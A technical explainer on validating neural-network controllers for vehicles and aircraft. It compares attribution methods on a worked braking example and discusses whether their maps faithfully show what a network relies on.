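# Validating neural network controllers in vehicles: what attribution and other local checks can show, and how system safety is established

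## What is a learned controller, and what does validating one mean?

A learned controller is a neural network that steers a vehicle, brakes it or plans its path, wholly or in part. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score, so nobody writes the rules for controlling the vehicle. The best-documented learned controllers drive cars or keep aircraft apart.

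Before a vehicle with a learned controller carries passengers or shares a road, somebody has to show that it is acceptably safe. Some methods examine one decision at a time. They map which pixels contributed most to a steering command, edit an image and check how the output changes, or prove that small changes to the input cannot alter the output much. Other evidence concerns the whole vehicle over many journeys and comes from simulation, road testing, accident records and the protective systems that take over when the network fails. It is easy to mistake a result about one decision for evidence about the safety of the whole vehicle.

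### The control loop

*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) describes a machine of this kind as one in which sensors send information to the controller, the controller sends decisions to the actuators, and the actuators act on the physical world. In a car, a camera or radar measures the scene, the network computes a command, and the steering motor or the brakes carry it out. The car's movement then affects what the sensors measure next, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The controller's output therefore helps determine its next input.

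Engineers at NVIDIA encountered this feedback early. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how they first tried a steering network on a small wheeled robot, because they did not yet have a car that a computer could drive. The robot followed a bicycle path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The team suspected that the training images covered recovery from a sideways shift but not from pointing in the wrong direction. After they added rotated images with matching steering corrections, the robot stayed on the path.

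### Five kinds of learned controller

The simplest kind is a small network that takes a few numbers as input. The standard research example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In operation, it looks up its advice in large certified tables. The tables for horizontal manoeuvres alone take up several gigabytes, which is a lot for a drone's avionics, so researchers trained 45 networks to approximate them. The networks total about 3 megabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) lists each network's five inputs as the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds. Each network returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either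 side. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs.

A camera-to-steering network has far more inputs. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network of about 250,000 weights to turn the image from one front-facing camera into a steering command. They had about 72 hours of recorded human driving. Training reduced the squared difference between the network's commands and the human driver's. For images that simulated an off-centre car, they adjusted the driver's command. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the test car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another.

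Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, using a score instead of human examples. At each step the policy chooses an action, the vehicle arrives in a new state, and a formula written by the engineers assigns a reward r. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) used this method to train cruise controllers that smooth out stop-and-go waves on motorways. A closely related controller, in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024), takes as input the speed and distance of the car in front and data about traffic further down the road. In the field test in November 2022, the researchers put 100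 vehicles on Interstate 24 in Nashville (*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, 2024). The operations research society INFORMS (2023) describes the fleet as carrying a variety of control algorithms, so the cars may not all have run a learned policy throughout.

An end-to-end planner maps sensor data to a planned path within one jointly trained network. "End-to-end" once implied a network with no recognisable parts. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many current systems contain maps, object lists or predictions of other road users, and count as end-to-end because their developers train these parts together to improve the final plan. The 2020 version of NVIDIA's PilotNet is an early road-tested example. It turns camera pixels into a desired trajectory, and a separate control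 system makes the car follow it. Using a single camera and no radar, lidar or map, it averaged about 500 km of motorway between human takeovers. Other software can test a planned path for collisions before the car follows it, which is a practical advantage over a bare steering command.

A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end planner built on a language model, which can also write reasons for what it does. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents the handling of rare and ambiguous traffic situations as the main promise of the approach. NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is an example, though most public information about it comes from the company itself. According to NVIDIA (2026), an Alpamayo model takes video from several cameras and produces a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds, with a text explaining the manoeuvre. The largest published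 model has 34 billion weights, compared with a quarter of a million in the network that steered the 2016 test car. The published models are meant for data centres, where developers use them to train smaller networks for the car. NVIDIA reports successful urban road tests of the first generation and expects the first production vehicles with such smaller networks in late 2026 or early 2027.

### Verification, validation and assurance

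Verification means checking that a controller meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specified behaviour is right for the intended use. Assurance is justified confidence on both points, supported by evidence and argument good enough for someone outside the project to rely on.

ACAS Xu shows how much the questions can differ because, unusually, its tables are a complete specification. Boniol and colleagues compared the advisories of five of the 45 networks with those in the tables, state by state. Where the tables give "clear of conflict", the networks agreed in 92% to 99% of states. Where the tables call for a turn, they agreed in only 57% to 70%. An average over all states would hide this weakness, since "clear of conflict" states make up a large part of the tables. A weak left turn in place of a strong left turn counts as a disagreement, just as a right turn would.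 And if the networks were trained on a different edition of the tables from the one used in the comparison, some of the disagreement comes from differences between the editions.

That is a poor result for verification against the tables. Yet *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks perform as well as the original table in simulation. Both findings can be true, because the two studies may have examined different networks, and a slightly wrong advisory in a simulated encounter may do no harm if a better one follows soon after. Good results in simulation don't guarantee safety, however. In 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted the lack of a proof that no collision can happen from any starting position. Passing verification against the tables doesn't guarantee safety either, since a network that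 copied them perfectly would also copy any bad advice in them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a similar division, called Overarching Properties. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) summarises it. "Intent" means that the defined behaviour is the desired one, which roughly matches validation. "Correctness" means that the implementation does what the definition requires under foreseeable conditions, which is verification. The FAA adds "acceptability", which means that anything the implementation contains beyond its intended behaviour must have no unacceptable effect on safety. Acceptability is hard to show for a learned controller, because nobody has a list of what else the network contains.

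### Why reading the code says little

Engineers can review hand-written software line by line and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. One demanding measure, included in the aviation software standard DO-178C, is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires testers to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a train's software releases the brakes only when the doors are closed and the signal is green, the tests must show that an open door alone keeps the brakes on, and that a red signal alone does too. Such tests are useful because each line of the program implements a rule that somebody intended.

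The program that runs an ACAS Xu network contains no such rules. It repeatedly multiplies incoming numbers by weights, adds them up, and replaces negative sums with zero. A single test input can execute every line, so code coverage can reach 100% after one encounter. The behaviour depends on the weights, and loading those of another network with the same layout changes the advice the aircraft gets without changing any code. A network with five inputs, six layers of 50 units each, and five outputs has about 13,300 weights, which a reviewer who opens the file sees as columns of decimals. Testers could treat each unit's switch between zero and a positive value as a decision and test both outcomes. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly 10⁹⁰, so a test suite that flips every switch at least once still leaves nearly all of them untried. Many of these combinations can never occur,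 but it is hard to determine which.

Tambon and colleagues conclude that the specification of such software has to include the data and the learning process. That is sensible, but it makes "as designed" hard to define. The design of the 2016 steering network amounts to a collection of recorded drives and an instruction to stay close to what the human did, which fixes the desired output only for the recorded images. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) looked for the parts of an image that most influenced PilotNet's steering. They found lane markings, road edges and roadside bushes. They regard the bushes as a useful cue that engineers would have found hard to anticipate. They may well be right, but no requirement mentioned bushes, so there is nothing to verify this dependence against.

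For a 2017 trade show in Las Vegas, the same team tuned a demonstration car on data from the show's test course, recorded during an unusual rainy spell. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes after the fencing and banners around the course changed. The engineers fixed both problems on site by retraining with images of the new conditions. One could argue that the car had worked as designed, because the training images defined its design and they showed a wet course with the old banners.

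A reward has a similar weakness, because a policy can score well on what it measures at the expense of something it omits or undervalues. Jang and colleagues compared their candidate controllers in simulation. In free-flowing traffic, one learned policy raised fuel economy from 36.9 to 49.4, about a third, while average speed fell from 71.9 to 55.8, more than a fifth. People have to decide whether this is good driving, because fuel economy alone can't show that. The controller that the team deployed showed neither the saving nor the slowdown in the same test.

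### Local checks, open loop and closed loop

A local check tests the controller at one input or at inputs close to it. For example, a local check might search a single road image for influential pixels, or prove that no slight change to one set of ACAS Xu inputs alters the advisory.

Tests that use many inputs are either open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, engineers feed the controller recorded inputs, and its outputs don't affect later inputs. For example, they might play back an hour of video and compare the network's steering with the human driver's, frame by frame. In a closed-loop test, each output moves the real or simulated vehicle, which changes the next input. Guan and colleagues note that comparison with recorded drives cannot measure how a system recovers from its own mistakes, because those mistakes don't change the recording.

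The simulator in the 2016 NVIDIA work turns a recording into a closed loop. It shows the network the first frame, and the network returns a steering command. A model of the car's motion then computes where that command would have taken the car, and the simulator warps the next frame to match the view from there. When the simulated car strays more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts a human intervention and puts the car back. The warping treats the ground as flat, which distorts cars, trees and anything else that stands up from the road. Closed-loop simulation is usually unrealistic in some similar way.

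Each result holds only for particular conditions. The operational design domain is the stated set of roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which the system is meant to work. PilotNet's 500 km between takeovers is a figure for motorways, so we can't draw conclusions from it about driving in a city centre.

### A braking controller

Real networks are too large to work through by hand. The following car-following controller is invented, and small enough that anyone can recompute its output. It commands a braking deceleration of

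max(0, 4b + 0.2c + 0.1(20 − g)) m/s²

where b is 1 if the brake light of the car ahead is lit and 0 if it is not, c is the closing speed in metres per second, and g is the gap to that car in metres. The formula has the same shape as one unit of an ACAS Xu network, a weighted sum with negative results replaced by zero. In the standard scene the brake light is lit, the cars are closing at 10 m/s and the gap is 20 m. So b = 1, c = 10 and g = 20, and the controller commands 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 m/s², which is hard braking.

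## What does an attribution method compute for a controller?

In the standard scene, the braking controller commands 6 m/s². An attribution method divides this figure among the three inputs, giving the brake light, the closing speed and the gap each a score for how much it contributed. When the input is a camera image, the method scores pixels or patches, and engineers usually display the scores as a coloured overlay called an attribution map.

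An input's contribution has to be measured against some alternative, so many methods need a baseline, a reference input that the engineer chooses. A sensible baseline for the braking controller is the same 20 m gap with the brake light off and no closing speed (b = 0, c = 0, g = 20). The controller commands 0 m/s² there, so the scores should account for a difference of 6 m/s² between that command and the one being explained.

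### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. Software computes the gradients for all inputs at once by working backwards through the network, as it does in training. In the standard scene, the gradient is 4 for the brake light, 0.2 for the closing speed and −0.1 for the gap. These rates have different units and don't divide the 6 m/s² among the inputs.

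Integrated gradients fix this by combining the gradients at many points between the baseline and the actual input. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give the score of input i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where f is the network, x is the actual input and x′ is the baseline. As α runs from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual scene. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is how far the input moved.

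For the braking controller, the line passes through scenes with b = α, c = 10α and g = 20. The command in these scenes is 6α, so the floor at zero doesn't change it and the gradients stay at 4, 0.2 and −0.1. The brake light changes by 1, so its attribution is 1 × 4 = 4. The closing speed changes by 10, so its attribution is 10 × 0.2 = 2. The gap doesn't change, so its attribution is 0.

The scores sum to 6, exactly the change in the output. This always holds for integrated gradients, because the scores together add up all the small changes in the output along the line. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over tens or hundreds of points. If the scores don't add up to the change in the output, the software used too few points.

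### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who produced it together. Here the inputs are the players and the network's output is the payoff. Write v(C) for the output when only the inputs in the set C are known. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the score of input i among n inputs as

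φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of inputs that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of inputs in C. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. The second is the change in output when i joins C. So if the inputs become known one at a time, φᵢ is the average change in output when i becomes known, over every possible order.

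Here, an unknown input takes its baseline value. The controller commands 0 when no input is known, 4 when only the brake light is known, 2 when only the closing speed is known, and 6 when both are known. Knowing the gap changes nothing because the gap equals its baseline. In all six orders in which the inputs can become known, the brake light adds 4, the closing speed 2 and the gap 0. These are the Shapley values, and they match the scores from integrated gradients. Like those scores, Shapley values always sum to the change in output.

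The two methods can disagree when the floor at zero takes effect. Suppose the car ahead is 100 m away, with its brake light lit and a closing speed of 10 m/s. The weighted sum is 4 + 2 − 8 = −2, so the controller doesn't brake. With the same baseline as before, the command is zero along the whole line, so integrated gradients give all three inputs a score of 0. The Shapley values are 2 for the brake light, 1 for the closing speed and −3 for the gap. The brake light adds 4 if it becomes known before the gap and nothing if it becomes known afterwards, so its average contribution is 2. An engineer who wants to know why the car isn't braking learns more from the Shapley values, because they show that the long gap cancelled out two reasons to brake.

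A network can't run with an input missing, so every method has to replace an unknown input with something, and a baseline value is only one option. Beechey and Şimşek define v(C) as the average output over all states that share the known values. Suppose that in half of the recorded scenes the brake light is lit and the closing speed is 10 m/s, in the other half the light is off and the closing speed is 0, and the gap is always 20 m. The average command is 3, so the scores for the standard scene have to sum to 6 − 3 = 3. In these recordings, knowing either the brake light or the closing speed reveals the other. Either input alone therefore raises the expected command from 3 to 6, and each gets a score of 1.5, even though the brake light adds twice as much to the command as the closing speed does.

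SHAP, short for Shapley Additive exPlanations, is a widely used family of methods for estimating such scores. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, usually fills in unknown inputs from recorded scenes without checking whether they fit the known ones. This gives the brake light 2 and the closing speed 1, which matches the proportions in the formula. But to compute these scores, the software has to evaluate scenes with a lit brake light and no closing speed, which never occur in the recordings. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, repeat the criticism that SHAP treats inputs as independent when in robotic systems they often aren't. Filling in inputs independently is better for showing how the controller's arithmetic uses each input, while averaging over matching states is better for showing how informative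 each input is in real traffic.

The exact formula needs the output for all 2ⁿ sets of the n inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so there are 32 sets. The 2016 steering network takes an image of 66 by 200 pixels, and the number of sets of its 13,200 pixels has nearly 4,000 digits. Software therefore groups pixels into patches and evaluates a random sample of the sets.

### Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

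Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output value and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it received among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its weighted sum:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the value of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance that unit k passes back. The braking controller is a single unit with the weighted sum 4b + 0.2c − 0.1g + 2. Its output of 6 splits into 4 for the brake light, 2 for the closing speed, −2 for the gap and 2 for the constant. The gap gets a negative score because the method has no chosen baseline and in effect measures from zero, so it compares a gap of 20 m with no gap at all. In a large network, some weighted sums are close to zero, and dividing by them produces very large scores. To avoid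 this, users add a small number to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately, and each variant produces somewhat different scores.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and store the results in grids called feature maps. It computes the gradient of the output with respect to every cell in a late layer's feature maps, then weights each map by its average gradient. Finally, it adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image.

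Grad-CAM requires only one run of the network and one partial backward pass, but its map is coarse. In the 2016 steering network, the grids in the last convolutional layer are 1 cell high and 18 cells wide. A Grad-CAM map from that layer could separate the left of the road from the right, but not a car's bonnet from the horizon.

### Masking methods

Masking methods hide parts of the input, run the network again and record how the output changes. They need only the network's inputs and outputs, while the methods described so far, apart from Shapley values, need access to its internals.

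RISE (randomised input sampling for explanation) runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and scores each pixel by the average output over the runs in which that pixel stayed visible. In the braking example, suppose each input keeps its true value in half of the runs and takes its baseline value in the other half. The average command is 5 when the brake light is visible, 4 when the closing speed is visible and 3 when the gap is visible. These scores don't sum to 6, and the gap scores 3 even though it has no effect, because 3 is the average over all the runs. RISE scores are therefore informative only when compared between regions.

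LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, creates altered copies of the input and fits a linear formula to the network's outputs for them. The fit gives more weight to copies close to the original, and the formula's coefficients are the scores. With the same on-off masks, LIME gives 4, 2 and 0 in the braking example, because the command there is a weighted sum of what is visible. If the network's behaviour is strongly curved near the input, the coefficients don't describe it accurately. Kernel SHAP also fits a linear formula to masked copies, but it weights the copies so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

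A related method, Anchors, returns a rule instead of scores. As Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe it, the method looks for conditions under which altered copies of the input keep the same prediction. For a car, the rule might be "brake light lit and gap under 25 m". Anchors suits a controller that chooses among a few actions better than one that outputs a number.

### Steering angles, action values and paths

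Most of these methods come from image classification, where the output of interest is one score for one label, such as "cat". Controllers have other kinds of output, so the engineer first has to reduce them to a single number, called the scalar target. Attribution scores always refer to that number.

A steering angle is already a single number, but it has a sign. If positive means right, a positive score means that a feature pushed the steering to the right. On a straight road, the left lane marking might contribute 5 degrees to the right and the right marking 5 degrees to the left. The command is then zero, although the network used both markings. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so applied directly, it shows only what pushed the steering to the right. To see what pushed it to the left, the engineer has to flip the sign of the output.

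Some learned controllers output a value for each possible action and choose the best one. An attribution of one action's value doesn't explain the choice. In ACAS Xu, for example, the distance to an approaching aircraft may shift the values of all five advisories by the same amount. Distance would then get a large attribution for "strong left", even though it had no influence on the choice between left and right. To explain the choice, engineers can instead attribute the difference between the values of the chosen action and the runner-up.

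Beechey and Şimşek separate three targets for attribution in policies trained by reinforcement learning. The first is the probability that the policy chooses a given action. The second is the predicted return, which is the policy's or an observer's estimate of the total reward to come. The third is the actual expected return. To compute it, they let the policy act without certain features in the state under study, use the full policy everywhere else, and calculate the average loss of reward. The three targets can give very different scores. For example, a feature that decides which of two equally good lanes the car takes has a large effect on the action and almost none on the return.

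A planned path is harder to reduce to one number. The path of an Alpamayo model has 64 points, each with at least two coordinates, so attributing each coordinate separately would produce at least 128 maps, which would be of little use. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses as that number the distance between the original path and the path that the planner produces when part of the image is hidden. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding coordinates of the two paths.

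This target is practical, but it ignores the direction of a change, so a region that pulls the path towards a cyclist can get the same score as one that pulls it away. A small change in heading also moves distant points on the path more than near ones, so the distant points can dominate the sum, although the next second of driving may matter more for safety. A plain gradient is useless for this target because the distance is zero, its minimum, at the original input, so there is no slope to measure. An engineer with a narrower question could choose another target, such as the planned speed after two seconds or the smallest distance to a particular pedestrian, and would get a different map from the same planner and scene.

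### Sufficiency and necessity

A region of the image is sufficient if the output stays the same when the planner sees only that region. It is necessary if the output changes when the region is hidden. Yang and colleagues measure both with the distance between paths. Let y be the original path, y(S) the path when only the regions in the set S are visible, and y(V∖S) the path when everything except S is visible:

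sufficiency(S) = −‖y(S) − y‖₂

necessity(S) = ‖y(V∖S) − y‖₂

A sufficiency of zero is perfect, and a larger necessity means the planner depends more on S. In the braking example, the brake light alone produces a command of 4 instead of 6, so its sufficiency is −2. Hiding it lowers the command from 6 to 2, so its necessity is 4.

The two measures can give opposite results for the same region. Suppose a planner can keep its lane using either the left or the right lane marking. The left marking is sufficient, because the path stays the same when everything else is hidden, but it isn't necessary, because the planner can use the right marking instead. The same is true of the right marking, so an engineer who hid one region at a time would conclude that neither marking mattered.

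To deal with such cases, Yang and colleagues add regions to a set one at a time and score each region by how much it improves a weighted sum of the two measures. With equal weights, both lane markings appear on the map. Adding the first marking raises sufficiency to zero. Adding the second raises necessity, because hiding the set now removes both markings and changes the path. In general, though, a region's score depends on which regions were added before it, and Shapley values avoid this only by averaging over all orders.

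Sufficiency in this sense holds for one particular way of hiding the rest of the image, such as painting it grey. For classifiers, Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe methods that prove a stronger claim, that the kept features fix the decision whatever values the remaining features take within the allowed range. These proofs take a lot of computation.

### Early uses in steering and ship docking

NVIDIA's engineers needed attribution maps that they could watch while the car was driving. Their method, VisualBackProp, averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer into one grid that shows where the layer is most active. It enlarges the deepest layer's grid to the size of the one before, multiplies the two, and repeats this with the result until it reaches the size of the image. Only places that are active in every layer stay bright. This takes less computation than running the network, and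 the method's developers reported maps similar to those of layer-wise relevance propagation with about a tenth of the computation or less.

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues used VisualBackProp in 2017 to find the lane markings and roadside bushes in PilotNet's images. The method shows where the convolutional layers are active, without using the steering angle or the later layers that turn this activity into a command. The team therefore also shifted the highlighted parts of the image sideways and left the rest in place. This changed the steering command almost as much as shifting the whole image did, while shifting only the background changed it far less. The shifts are much better evidence than the map alone that the network used the highlighted parts.

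*Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021), by Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas, studied attribution for a policy that docks a ship in simulation, using Kernel SHAP, LIME and linear model trees. The policy has two hidden layers of 400 units. Its nine inputs describe the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, its speeds, the nearest obstacle and whether it has touched anything. Its five outputs set the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them.

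A linear model tree is a simpler copy of the policy. It sorts each situation through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the berth is more than 50 m ahead, until it reaches one of several hundred endpoints, called leaves. Each leaf has its own linear formula for the thruster commands. The policy steers the ship while the tree runs alongside it and supplies the scores. Gjærum and colleagues chose this approach because SHAP was too demanding to run in real time. If the formula in a leaf gives input i the weight wᵢ, the score is

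Iᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / Σⱼ |wⱼxⱼ|

In the standard scene, the braking controller is a leaf with the formula 4b + 0.2c − 0.1g + 2, where b is the brake light, c the closing speed and g the gap. The brake light gets a score of 0.5, the closing speed 0.25 and the gap −0.25. As with relevance propagation, the gap gets a negative score because its contribution is measured relative to a gap of zero, and the constant gets no score.

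The scores describe the tree, so they explain the policy only as well as the tree imitates it. The first published tree had 681 leaves and an average error of about 8% to 9% of each output's range. A second study, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022), built trees that split first on the ship's position and heading, then on obstacles and finally on speeds. One of these trees had 312 leaves and average errors of 1.3% to 2.2%. Another, with only 100 leaves, was more accurate than a 467-leaf tree built without this order. But small average errors can add up over a manoeuvre, and when the trees controlled the ship, they docked it less reliably than the policy did.

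The scores also reflect only the formula in the leaf, not the tests that led to it. If the tree tests whether an obstacle is within 10 m and then uses a formula that doesn't include the obstacle's distance, that distance gets a score of zero even though it determined which formula applies. The scores can also jump when the ship's state moves from one leaf to the next, even though the policy itself changes smoothly.

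With nine inputs and five outputs, there are 45 scores at every moment. To make them readable for a ship's operator, the second study drops the signs, adds up each input's scores over the five outputs, and merges the inputs into four groups: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. The operator can see that obstacles matter at this moment, but not in which direction they influence the controller's outputs. The sum also gives the scores for a thruster's angle the same weight as those for its force, even when the force is zero and the angle has no effect.

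### Current methods and their cost

Researchers still use the same families of methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews over 250 papers selected up to 2024 and describes SHAP and LIME as methods borrowed from the explanation of classifiers. It identifies 34 papers that copy a policy into a simpler model, as the docking studies do, and half of those 34 use decision trees. The biggest change in recent work is the effort to reduce the computation that attribution requires for larger controllers.

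For policies with numerical inputs, Beechey and Şimşek train extra networks to estimate Shapley values. One network receives states in which some inputs are hidden by replacing them with a value that never occurs naturally, and it learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Because it doesn't receive the hidden inputs, it learns the average of those probabilities over the states that match the visible ones, which is the v(C) in the Shapley formula. A second network learns to output the scores for all inputs at once. Since these scores may not add up exactly to the required total, a final step spreads the difference equally among the inputs.

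After training, an explanation takes about one run of the second network, while an exact calculation requires 2ⁿ averages over the state space. However, the method adds two networks, and either can be wrong. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the scores are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible weights, which no one can guarantee in practice. Their proof also covers only states that the policy visits. An engineer investigating a near miss often wants to explain a state that the policy has rarely or never visited, for which there is the least training data.

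Explaining end-to-end planners with several cameras takes much more computation, because each masked image requires another run of the whole planner. Yang and colleagues compared three methods on planners that take six camera images. RISE uses random masks. EAGLE builds a set of image patches by searching for the best patch to add at each step. Their own method ranks groups of neighbouring patches and then the patches within each group, which takes fewer runs. The table gives the average time in seconds to explain one planned path.

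| Planner | RISE | EAGLE | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 320 | 1,289 | 268 |
| UniAD | 1,539 | 6,361 | 1,270 |
| GenAD | 203 | 658 | 174 |

Even the fastest combination takes almost three minutes for a path that covers a few seconds of driving. Explaining 1,000 paths of UniAD with EAGLE, one after another, would take about 74 days. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't run in real time, and suggest gradient-based or hybrid methods to make that possible. A gradient or a Grad-CAM map takes about as much computation as one or two extra runs of the network, and integrated gradients take as many runs as there are points on the line. Masking and region search are therefore realistic for selected recorded scenes, for example after an incident. Producing attribution scores while the car is driving requires gradients, a simpler copy of the controller or a network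 trained to predict the scores.

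## Does an attribution show what the network relied on?

In the standard scene, the braking controller's attribution scores were 4 for the brake light, 2 for the closing speed and 0 for the gap. The baseline had the brake light off, no closing speed and a gap of 20 m. Changing the baseline gap to 50 m changes the scores, even though the scene and the controller stay the same. The scores must still sum to 6 because the command at the new baseline is also 0 m/s².

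| Baseline gap | Method | Brake light | Closing speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Both methods | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 m | Integrated gradients | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 50 m | Shapley values | 2.83 | 1.33 | 1.83 |

Along the line from the new baseline to the scene, the weighted sum rises from −3 to 6. The command can't go below zero, so it stays at 0 for the first third of the line, where the gradients are also zero. Under integrated gradients, each input's attribution is therefore two thirds of what it adds to the weighted sum. The brake light adds 4, so it gets 4 × 2/3 = 2.67. The gap shrinks by 30 m at 0.1 per metre, which adds 3, so it gets 3 × 2/3 = 2.

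The gap's score has gone from zero to a third of the total, although the controller is the same. Both sets of scores are correct, but they answer different questions. The 20 m baseline is used to explain why the car brakes harder than it would at the same distance behind a car that isn't braking or getting closer. The gap is the same in both situations, so it can't explain the difference. The 50 m baseline is used to explain why the car brakes harder than it would with the car ahead much farther away, and the short gap is part of the reason. An investigator who concluded from the first set that the controller ignores the gap would be mistaken, because a gap 10 m shorter would have raised the braking command by 1 m/s².

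An engineer can draw the wrong conclusion about what a network's output depends on even when software has computed the attribution correctly. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches that dependence. The problem is easy to miss with camera images, because a common baseline is an all-black image. Integrated gradients multiply each score by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so a black pixel scores zero however strongly the network responds to it. A pedestrian in black clothes could therefore be almost absent from the map. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) compared two baselines for integrated gradients and found that the choice affected how useful the scores were. They add that nobody can tell in advance which baseline is right without strong knowledge of the data and the network.

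### Randomising the network

If a map shows what a trained network relies on, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. The network reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

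Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers the team randomised. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores were scrambled almost from the start, but the outline of a bird stayed recognisable after the team had randomised many layers, because the method multiplies by the input. An engineer who looked only at the brightness of the map could have mistaken a randomised network for a working one.

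Adebayo and colleagues also ran a simple edge detector, which uses no network, and its output looked much like some of the attribution maps. This should concern anyone who checks driving networks by eye, because an edge detector run on a road image would pick out lane markings, kerbs and the outlines of cars, which is roughly what the engineer hopes to see. VisualBackProp, the method NVIDIA used on PilotNet, would necessarily fail the first stages of the weight test, because randomising layers that it doesn't use can't change its map.

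Later work partly confirmed and partly corrected this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising the weights changed the maps from every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the weights are. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, because it highlighted the object that determined the label and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The 2018 criticism of that method now looks too strong, but the warning about judging maps by eye still applies.

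The tests have become routine. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the weight test on its new classifier. But the tests are easy to pass. A method that returned random noise computed from the weights would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did. The two-object version is more demanding and would suit driving. Engineers could train one controller to follow the lane markings and another to follow the car ahead, on the same images, and check whether the maps differ accordingly.

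### Deletion and insertion curves

Other tests check a ranking of inputs against the network's output. In a deletion test, software replaces the inputs with baseline values one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records the output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the inputs in the same order, and a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. The two tests measure necessity and sufficiency, as Yang and colleagues define them, at every step instead of for one chosen set of inputs.

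The two baselines for the braking controller produce different rankings of its inputs, so insertion looks like a way to choose between them. The table gives the controller's command before any input is restored and after each one is restored.

| Ranking | Insertion from the 20 m baseline | Insertion from the 50 m baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Brake light, closing speed, gap | 0, 4, 6, 6 | 0, 1, 3, 6 |
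| Brake light, gap, closing speed | 0, 4, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 4, 6 |

Each ranking does better when the deletion test uses the baseline that produced it. Because the test needs a baseline too, it can't show which ranking was right. Deletion towards the 50 m baseline gives 6, 2, 0, 0 for both rankings, so it doesn't distinguish them.

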